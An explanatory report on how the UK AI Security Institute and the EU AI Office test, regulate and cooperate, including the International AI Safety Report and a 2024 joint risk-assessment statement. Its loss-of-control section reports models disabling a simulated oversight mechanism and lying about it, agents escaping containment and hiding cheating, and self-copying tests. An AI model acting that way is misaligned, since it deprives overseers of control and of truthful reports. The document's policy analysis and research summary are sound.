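# Working ties between the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

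## The two bodies and what each is for

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government research body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models. The European AI Office (EU AI Office) is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, on the companies that build such models. The two have dealt with each other since 2024 through an international network of government institutes, joint tests, people who moved between them and an expert review of the science. They want to know much the same things about a new model, but the EU AI Office can fine a company that withholds one, while UK AISI has no legal power to demand access.

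Both bodies work mainly on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The AI Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a model to be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It excludes models that a company is still using for research or development before putting them on the market, an exception that matters a good deal for timing. Some general-purpose models work as agents, which plan, use tools and carry out a task over many steps. An agent told to repair a program will read the code, change it, run it and try again if it fails, without a person typing each instruction.

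The Act adds a category of systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, damage to fundamental rights and AI that escapes human control. A model falls into the systemic-risk category if it passes a numerical threshold, which the Commission may revise, or if the Commission designates it. The Commission's published questions and answers list a model's tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools among the grounds for designation.

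An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a mock company network and see how far it breaks in. They adjust prompts, tools and settings so that the test shows the most the model can do (capability elicitation), and then score the attempts. Scoring takes judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to refuse dangerous requests. When such a model refuses a task in a test of dangerous skills, it may be unable to do the task or just unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it preferred overstating the model's abilities to missing one. A tester who counted them as failures would report a weaker model from the same transcripts.

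### The British institute

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a parliamentary answer, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025), a minister described its purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute does not write rules. According to the institute, its staff test leading models before and after release, study ways to make them safer, and hand out more than £15 million in research grants. They also publish some of their testing software, notably Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations.

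The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its life, until the Prime Minister broke up that department on 22 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, though the institute's home page still places it in DSIT. Computer Weekly reported that Ruth Anderson, a government spokeswoman in Parliament, named its new home as the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This is consistent with the move to the Cabinet Office, because the new office houses both the Prime Minister's own staff at No 10 and the Cabinet Office's core functions. In September, the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*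 (2026).

UK AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised it a further lump sum of £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute employs more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, strategy and operations teams. According to DSIT's annual report, by July 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers.

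Those agreements are voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the developers' goodwill. Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. The developers' goodwill came under strain in September 2026.

### The European office

The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, which took effect on 21 February. The AI Act was not yet law, though negotiators had reached a political agreement on it on 8 December 2023. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives urgency as a reason for starting preparations before the Act was formally adopted. The Commission also argued that the spread and complexity of AI called for expertise at EU level and a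 single structure to follow the development of models, talk to scientists and take a leading part in testing and enforcement.

The Office is less independent than its name might suggest. It is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, and works to that department's annual management plan. The founding decision gives the Office a second job besides enforcement, which is to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI and help European competitiveness. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including one for robotics, one for health and life science and one for "AI for Societal Good". Two of the six, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", do most of the work of enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

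That division matters for any comparison of size. In mid-2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the safety and compliance units at 71 people combined around the start of August, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. So the part of the Office that resembles UK AISI has fewer than half as many technical people, and the Office as a whole has legal and promotional work that UK AISI has never had.

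Funding is harder to compare, because the AI Office's founding decision sets no sum to put beside UK AISI's £66 million. Under the decision, officials already working in the department or redeployed within it staff the Office, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for other staff and operations.

The Office lacks the British institute's money but has legal powers over companies that provide general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it run its own evaluations, and Article 93 lets it call for corrective measures. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that these powers formally belong to the Commission, which has exclusive authority over general-purpose models and delegates it to the Office. The companies' duties took effect a year before the Office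 could enforce them. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

### One model, two examinations

Suppose a company has trained a model that seems able to find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. The company plans to release the model in six weeks, and its own engineers have tested it and think the risk is acceptable. Each of the two bodies now has to find out whether the model is dangerous.

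UK AISI can start testing a model at once if the company lets it. Its staff may ask for early access, technical details and anything else they think the tests need, and the company may agree to all, some or none of it. If the company agrees, the testers run their own evaluations of how much the model would help an attacker, how well its safeguards resist misuse and perhaps how it behaves as an agent with little supervision. This gives them first-hand evidence while the company can still change the model.

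If a company releases a model unchanged despite what the testers found, UK AISI cannot invoke a rule or impose a fine. Telling the company about the findings still has practical value, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. The institute can also inform allied governments and brief the Prime Minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that at the end of November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI.

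The EU AI Office has the opposite problem. Six weeks before release, the model arguably falls outside the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, because the company is still developing it and has not put it on the market. On a plain reading, then, the Office's power to inspect and test the model begins at release. The Office may still learn about the model earlier. In the year before August 2026, it received information from companies and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it has said that these talks remain its preferred first step. Companies that expect a formal request later have good reason to talk early.

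Once a model is on the market, the Office can use Article 91 to request the company's technical documentation, its account of the model's capabilities, its risk assessments and any other information the Office needs to judge compliance. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to run their own evaluations, so the Office receives largely the company's own evidence about its model. In practice, enforcement relies on the Code of Practice, which is voluntary and shows companies how to meet the Act's duties. Martino Lena objects that the Code leaves companies to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. If the Office sees a score without knowing how the company counted refusals, it could easily misjudge the model.

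Article 92 addresses that, but the Office can use it only on two grounds, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it. In the example, a panel member might notice that the new model writes working attacks, or an employee might report through the Office's whistleblower channel that the company's tests were inadequate. The Office could then request access through a programming interface or other technical means, up to the source code, and could appoint outside experts to do the testing. The Act calls these "requests", but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a company that refuses access faces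 a fine.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Office to ask the company to reduce the risk when the Office's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Office can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it may open a structured dialogue before making any of these requests. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the ceiling for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

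UK AISI probably sees a model before the EU AI Office does, but the Office has more power to act on it. Both advantages are limited. UK AISI gets early access only as long as companies choose to give it, and a recall from the European market weeks after release does little about attacks already carried out. The Office also has far less practice at evaluating models. By March 2025 UK AISI had evaluated 16 and the Office none, according to *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) on how the two might work together.

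### Working together and coming to work alike

The gaps on each side are an obvious reason to cooperate, and Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four levels of engagement. In collaboration, staff of both bodies work jointly on one problem. In coordination, each body adapts its own work so that the results fit together and tests are not repeated needlessly. In communication, one side passes on information without expecting the other to act on it. Separation is reserved for work that is too sensitive to share, or where priorities differ. The brief puts evaluations that need sensitive information or deep access to a model under separation, because a company that voluntarily lends a model to British testers may not want the results to reach a regulator in Brussels.

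Cooperation involves contact between the two bodies, while technical convergence means that their methods and standards of evidence become more alike, whether or not they work together. For example, British and European testers could meet every month and run a joint test, but still score a model's refusals in opposite ways. They could also never speak and yet score refusals the same way because both had read the same research. Meetings, agreements and joint publications are evidence of cooperation. Showing convergence requires comparing how each body designs a test, what it counts as a pass and how sure it wants to be before it calls a model dangerous.

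The two bodies' testing methods may converge even with little contact, because both examine models from the same few companies and anyone can download Inspect, which several other national institutes already use. But their different duties give them reasons to test differently. If the EU AI Office relies on a test to justify a fine, it has to expect the company's lawyers to examine the method closely, so it has reason to prefer procedures it can document and repeat. When UK AISI briefs a minister before a model's release, a rougher result that is ready in time may be more useful.

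## The International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

British and European officials worked on the International AI Safety Report (the Report) before they first tested a model together. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Report. It summarises other researchers' findings on the abilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them, and its writers run no tests of their own. UK AISI supplies most of the administrative staff, and an adviser from the EU AI Office has commented on drafts on the EU's behalf.

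### From Bletchley to the second edition

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries present agreed to support an independent review, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. The EU joined in its own right, alongside six member states. The statement limited the review to existing research and ruled out policy or regulatory recommendations, which presumably made it easier to sign up governments with very different plans for AI, including China and the United States.

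Bengio's team had about six months to produce an interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, which came out in May 2024, just before the next summit, in Seoul. In it, Bengio (2024) explained that he had kept companies out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest and had consulted very few civil society groups. Companies and civil society groups both took part in the first full edition of January 2025, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed before publication. The number of contributing experts rose from 75 to 96.

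The full edition was partly out of date when it appeared. In a note added to *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) explained that his writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024. OpenAI had since shared early results for o3, a model that did much better than any before it on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio asked readers to bear this in mind when reading the risk assessments.

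His remedy was to publish short updates between the full editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025 and covered new abilities and their risks. The second, from November, covered safeguards, and in it Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that skilled attackers could still get past a model's defences about half the time if they had ten tries.

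The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise with the most capable systems. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered, and left wider concerns such as human rights to other bodies.

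This brought the Report closer to UK AISI's work and further from part of the EU AI Office's. The 2026 edition has sections on cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control but none on damage to fundamental rights, though the European Commission counts all five as systemic risks. The Report also uses that term differently. It classes cyberattacks as "malicious use" and loss of control as "malfunctions", and reserves "systemic risks" for effects on jobs and human autonomy.

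Bengio has since taken on a similar task at the United Nations, where he co-chairs a scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first findings, which were published on 1 July 2026 and cover human rights, child safety and the economy as well as security. Governments can now draw on both reviews, and the UN's covers much of what the 2026 edition left out.

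### How a draft becomes an edition

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the interim and first full editions. The Chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat, the Report's administrative staff, advises him on the appointments and handles recruitment.

The writers then draft their sections. More than 30 people worked on the 2026 edition under two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Most of them came from universities and research organisations. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team put the sections together and sent the whole text to the senior advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and the Expert Advisory Panel.

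Governments take part through this panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the EU, the UN and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Under the 2024 rules the panel meets at least twice during work on each report, and its members comment on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. If the members cannot agree, the Chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

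As Chair, Bengio therefore has the final say over the report, including its wording. The 2024 rules predate the second edition, but Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the Chair still had "ultimate responsibility" and that the panel provided only technical feedback.

The UK government took inspiration for these rules from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. Governments must agree on every line of the climate panel's summaries for policymakers, whereas they don't vote on any line of the Report. Scientists can therefore work faster and don't have to negotiate wording with diplomats, but a government can more easily disown a finding it dislikes.

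The UK government claimed on its page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content. That is hard to take literally, since several nominees work for governments and all nominees may comment on drafts. Yi Zeng, China's nominee, was pleased that the interim edition had incorporated his "major suggestions", according to the government's May 2024 press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. The rules support the more modest claim that no government can force or block a change.

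### What Britain and the EU contribute

Britain contributes far more. Its government commissioned the Report and owns the copyright, and a British minister has written a foreword to the interim edition and to both full editions. UK AISI provided eight members of the secretariat in January 2025 and nine in February 2026. The rest, two in 2025 and five in 2026, came from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. UK AISI also commented on the interim edition, as did British research organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

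The front matter of the editions lists no sum of money from Britain or the EU. A UK government press release from January 2025 credits DSIT with "operational support", which would include the secretariat, but doesn't give its cost. The UK government agreed with the other countries to keep the secretariat only until they settled on a long-term international home. It was still at UK AISI in February 2026, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

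The EU itself has one listed nominee, Juha Heikkilä. Bengio listed him in May 2024 under DG Connect, the Commission department that contains the EU AI Office, and in January 2025 under the Office itself. The UK government's July 2025 list of the *International AI Safety Report* panel, prepared during work on the second edition, gives his post as Adviser for Artificial Intelligence at the Office. The Office therefore acted for the EU until at least July 2025, but the 2026 front matter names only the EU and no person. Heikkilä's title does not connect him with either of the units that do most of the enforcement.

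The full editions list no EU institution among the organisations thanked for reviewing drafts, and no member of the Commission has written a foreword. But Europeans have done a good deal of the work. Prunkl is at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, and six member states have their own nominees. Several contributors, including Bengio, also helped draft the EU's Code of Practice.

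Britain's named nominees to the panel were Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, for the interim edition and Chris Johnson, DSIT's chief scientific adviser, for the first full one. Neither came from UK AISI, whose staff instead collate comments on drafts, including those from an adviser at the EU AI Office. This contact has been regular over several years, but it concerns how to describe published evidence. The Office does not learn through it how UK AISI designs or scores a test, unless UK AISI has published the results.

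### Disagreement over loss of control

Experts disagree especially widely about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. Some experts, they write, consider even human extinction plausible. Others do not, because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues cite published work for each view, but do not count its supporters, give it a probability or say which view is right. They call loss of control a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

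The International AI Safety Report also looks for the source of the disagreement. Loss of control would require AI systems with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so. The report reviews the evidence on each.

The International AI Safety Report describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But according to the Report, agents at the start of 2026 still failed at long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they could not pass the identity checks for renting computing power. Some of the figures on self-copying come from UK AISI's tests of two models, so the institute is a source for the Report as well as its host.

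The evidence on tendency was thinner. Chatbots had threatened users, for example, but the International AI Safety Report found it unclear whether such incidents were early signs of anything worse. Opportunity depends largely on people, who decide whether an AI system may open accounts, run code or work on a power grid. Separating these steps at least lets a sceptic and a pessimist find out which one they disagree about.

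The International AI Safety Report attributes opposing views to experts and never to nominees, so readers cannot find out where any government stands. The interim edition has a page for dissent within the panel, but only one of the 32 nominees used it. Bengio records there that Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, found the tone too negative and considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The second edition moved further from what he had asked for. Heikkilä and McLean entered no objection on loss of control or anything else. They may have agreed with the text, or they may have had reservations they did not want in print.

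Bengio is much blunter when he speaks in his own name. According to the February 2026 edition, which he chaired, current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Seven months later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that in recent months AI agents had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers to hide cheating. The contrast arises partly because that edition could not have covered these newer incidents, and partly because the Report's rules oblige him to present both sides of a scientific dispute, which he need not do in a speech.

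### What joint backing proves

Britain and the EU both back the report, but this is weak evidence that they agree about AI. Every edition carries a disclaimer separating its contents from the views of the governments that supported it. The panel's terms go slightly further and call for members to "share and promote the findings" at home. Seoighe, in Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), described his role as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts. Ministers can still ignore the findings, even if a nominee does all this conscientiously.

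The American case shows that a government's place on the panel is only loosely connected to the scientists' work on the Report. The United States had a nominee for the first full edition, and the UK government still listed one in July 2025. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the panel, but researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were still writing for the Report. A government can likewise keep its nominee and ignore the scientists.

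British ministers have praised the Report. The UK government reported in 2024 that Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, expected it to play a "substantial role" in the talks at Seoul. In a letter presenting the 2025 edition to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, DSIT called it a landmark for international collaboration and saw progress towards a consensus on risks. These statements are good evidence that Britain valued the Report as diplomacy, but they don't show that any of its findings changed a minister's decision.

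Relying on the Report would mean using it in specific decisions. The EU AI Office might cite it to explain why a model posed a systemic risk, or UK AISI might use it to decide which test results warranted a warning to ministers. The second edition would give neither body much help with such decisions on loss of control. Among the gaps in the evidence, Bengio and colleagues include researchers' continuing difficulty in saying how capable a model must be before the danger justifies mandatory measures. British and European officials can accept every finding in that section and still set different thresholds.

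## The founding of the Network and the joint statement on risk, 2024

While Bengio's writers were finishing the first full edition of the Report, British and European officials in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) were drafting principles for assessing a model's risks. The Network, a group of ten government institutes and offices, first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and changed its name in December 2025.

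### From Seoul to San Francisco

According to TIME, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and other governments followed. On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU met in Seoul and agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024) expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network".

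A UK government press release of the same day presented this as a commitment to launch the network. The text is more tentative, listing steps that the leaders "may" take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations together. The leaders also intended to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their methods, which roughly means that one institute's results would fit with another's.

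The membership changed between Seoul and San Francisco. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement, and *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both as potential members. But in September 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed Kenya as the last member for the time being. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France has its own seat, while Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

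The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. The launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the US standards agency, describes it as a technical working meeting. Experts from the member governments met with AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from other governments. They divided the work into three tracks.

Track 1 dealt with synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Members discussed ways to show that content comes from AI and to stop models from producing child sexual abuse material. They published a research agenda, for which the United States, Australia, South Korea and three private funders pledged more than $11 million. None of the pledges came from Britain or the EU.

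Track 2 covered model testing, and its main product was a series of joint tests. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) gives the long-term aim as "complementary testing" among the members. Track 3, led by Britain and the EU, covered risk assessment, which starts from test results but also involves judging how likely harm is, how bad it would be and what to do about it.

### A forum without powers

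In their mission statement, the members describe the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". It is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its members. The United States became the first chair, but when the members arrived in San Francisco they still had to discuss the details of governance, structure and how often to meet. Before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, had raised larger questions, including whether to have a secretariat, tiers of membership and joint funding, and whether to admit China or AI companies. NIST's fact sheet mentions neither a secretariat nor a common budget.

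A loose forum suited a group with such different laws. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international expert body, contrasts the EU's binding rules with the British and American preference for voluntary compliance and testing before release. Japan also relied on non-binding guidance, backed by a strong culture of following it. The Network did not have to reconcile these systems because it had no power over its members. Their agreements there could neither give UK AISI a right to demand access to a model nor relieve a company of its duties under the AI Act.

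### The joint statement and its six aspects

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* is dated 20 November 2024, is fewer than a thousand words long and lists no authors. The European Commission wrote that the EU AI Office had coordinated it "with the UK", without specifying UK AISI, while NIST credited the Network as a whole. The evidence for the Office's leading role is therefore the Commission's own account, though no other member seems to have disputed it.

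The statement covers "advanced AI systems", which the members take to include what the British government then called frontier AI, what the White House had called dual-use foundation models in a 2023 executive order, and what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models. Cortés and colleagues argue that such differences in terminology hinder international cooperation. The members did not settle on one term, so each could interpret the statement using the terms of its own policy.

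The joint statement then sets out six aspects of a good risk assessment. These are easier to judge with an example, such as the hacking model from the first section.

An assessment should be **actionable**, so that it can directly inform measures to reduce the risk. Before testing the hacking model, an assessor would decide what result would be too dangerous and what should happen then. If the model took over a mock company network unaided in, say, more than one attempt in ten, the developer might have to limit access to vetted security firms. The members mention thresholds as one example of how to make an assessment actionable, and say that assessors "can" define the tolerable level of risk in advance. They do not give a level or say who should choose it.

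**Transparency** applies to both methods and results, "to the greatest extent possible". The assessor would publish the kinds of task the model attempted, how many tries it had, which tools it could use and how the scorers counted refusals, but would keep working attacks secret. The members accept that requirements may vary with the sensitivity of the information and with the organisation doing the assessment, and that disclosure should take account of safety, privacy and commercial interests.

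The **comprehensive** aspect is the most demanding. The members want assessors to connect a model's abilities to the harm it could do in use, including when people adopt it on a large scale, so a score on the mock network would not be enough. The assessor would have to estimate how many attackers might use the model, whom they could hit and how quickly defenders could repair the flaws. The members also want assessors to consider benefits, such as the model helping defenders find those flaws first. Estimates should be falsifiable as well. A trial could disprove the claim that "the safeguards will stop an unskilled user from breaking into this network", but not the claim that "the model may pose some cyber risk".

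A **multistakeholder** assessment must include views from companies, civil society, universities and government, when assessors design it and when they interpret the results. For the hacking model, computer scientists would work with people who defend real networks, and might consult hospitals or power companies that the attacks could hit. The members want assessors to consider these views, but not necessarily to follow them.

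An **iterative** assessment takes place at regular intervals during a model's development, before its release and while it is in use. The assessor would test an early version of the hacking model, repeat the tests once the developer had added safeguards, and test it again when customers connected it to new tools. The assessor would also use reports of misuse in the next round. This aspect most clearly supports testing before release, but the members do not say who must give testers access to an unreleased model.

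Finally, **reproducible** work is work that an independent evaluator can repeat and check. The assessor would record the exact model version, prompts, tools, time limits and scoring rules, and keep the transcripts. The Network had recent evidence that this matters, as NIST reported that small differences in method could affect the results of the Network's first joint test. A second evaluator would also need the same version of the model, which often only the company can supply, and the members do not discuss how to get it.

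### How much was agreed

Britain and the EU gave up very little by agreeing to these principles. Each already had its own reasons to want transparent and reproducible work. The members also qualified both principles with "to the extent possible" or similar words, so neither body had to publish anything it wanted to keep confidential.

The members found repeated assessment nearly as easy to accept. UK AISI tested models before release, and the Office would later supervise models on the market. Neither could guarantee assessment at every stage, because UK AISI depended on companies for access and the Office was still almost two years from being able to use its powers. The members dealt with this by asking for assessment at each stage "as appropriate".

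The comprehensive and multistakeholder aspects could have been difficult to put into practice. UK AISI would struggle to involve hospitals and civil society groups in testing a model that a company had lent it in confidence for a few weeks. The Office has to consider risks to fundamental rights, which are much harder to test for than hacking. But the members set no minimum list of harms or form of consultation, so each body could call its existing practice comprehensive.

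A more general sentence near the beginning of the joint statement removes most of the remaining pressure on individual members by letting them "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments" in line with international and domestic frameworks. This protects both the AI Act and a research institute's informal arrangements with companies.

The joint statement set no threshold for any risk, although sixteen companies had promised six months earlier, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed at Seoul, to set thresholds for their own models. It placed no duty on companies to share models, hand over documents or fix what testers found, and it attached no consequence to a bad result. If an assessment met all six aspects and found that the hacking model was too dangerous to release, the statement would give nobody a new reason to stop the release.

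The statement also leaves questions of method open. Two assessors who scored refusals in opposite ways could both satisfy the six principles and still report different levels of danger. The statement is therefore weak evidence of technical convergence, though it shows that officials from both sides could describe risk assessment in the same words.

The joint statement was worth putting on record when several members were still building their institutes, because an assessor who published nothing, tested a model only after release or treated a benchmark score as a measure of harm would be out of step with it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also presented the six aspects as something to build on, possibly through joint risk assessments, so numbers and procedures could have come later.

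### After the Paris summit

At first the members planned to go further. NIST announced that the members would use the San Francisco meeting to gather ideas on how to "operationalize" a shared approach and draw up a roadmap. The European Commission expected Track 3 to discuss how to advance the work before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Japan AISI had the most concrete plan. Its *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), published days before the Paris summit, said it would work with the other institutes to break the joint statement down into specific actions and develop evaluation methods from it. The report also warned that the discussions in Paris could decide whether the Network kept its existing themes or chose new ones.

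Slides by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, list the Network's chair as undecided from the summit until July. Track 3 still existed in some form, because the institute's head told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*, that members would present findings from all three tracks in Vancouver in July. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists two papers from that meeting, a research agenda on AI-generated content and the results of a joint test, and neither is a sequel to the joint statement.

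The next annual account from Tokyo, Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), does not mention one either. It covers the Network's meetings up to February 2026 and describes joint tests as the core of the work since Paris. Members may have continued to discuss risk assessment in private, and some of that work probably moved into the joint tests, since the plans for the third test in the Korean slides include ranking risks and modelling threats. But the Network did not publish a document setting out the specific actions Japan had hoped for.

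By early 2026 the Network's members were treating part of the 2024 joint statement as an open question. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records their agreement that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. They had not agreed whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the property a test measures could lead to real harm. This does not quite contradict the joint statement, since testers can measure an ability and leave others to work out the danger. But the comprehensive aspect of the statement was about connecting abilities to harm, and the Network was now concentrating on measuring abilities.

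Its first best-practice guidance, published in July 2026, continued in that direction. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define a test's objective, make results comparable, bring out a model's abilities and keep proper logs. The topics do not include setting a tolerable level of risk. A separate paper that the French institute published alongside the guidance came closest to the actionable aspect, advising evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which decision their results could change.

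## The political split of 2025 and the proposals for a direct link

In February 2025, three months after the Network's first meeting, Britain refused to sign an international declaration on AI that many EU governments supported. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The European Commission was also talking less about rules and more about investment. In March, eight researchers from think tanks and universities nonetheless proposed that UK AISI and the EU AI Office sign an agreement and share researchers. The two bodies do not appear to have done either.

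### The Paris declaration

The AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's closing declaration. They promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI and made sustainability a priority. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the participants also aimed to "bridge digital divides" in access to the technology.

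The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with harder questions of national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that a Downing Street spokesman also said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". He denied that Britain was following the United States, which had also refused to sign.

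These reasons are vague. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, including one on sustainability, so that theme alone cannot explain the refusal. The obvious alternative explanation is that the government wanted to stay close to Washington. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept "opportunities to work closely with our US partners", but that is weak evidence of the government's motives. The complaint about national security at least matched what the government did next.

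### A new name for the institute

On 14 February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would focus on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, and a new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

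Kyle said the change would also help Britain "unleash AI and grow the economy", because people would use AI more if they trusted it. The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute tests Anthropic's models, but a separate government unit had arranged the partnership.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement on 24 February, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he wrote that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that his department dealt with bias and discrimination elsewhere. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that it had concentrated on security from the start. But UKAuthority quoted Birtwistle as saying that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from ‘safety’ towards ‘national security’".

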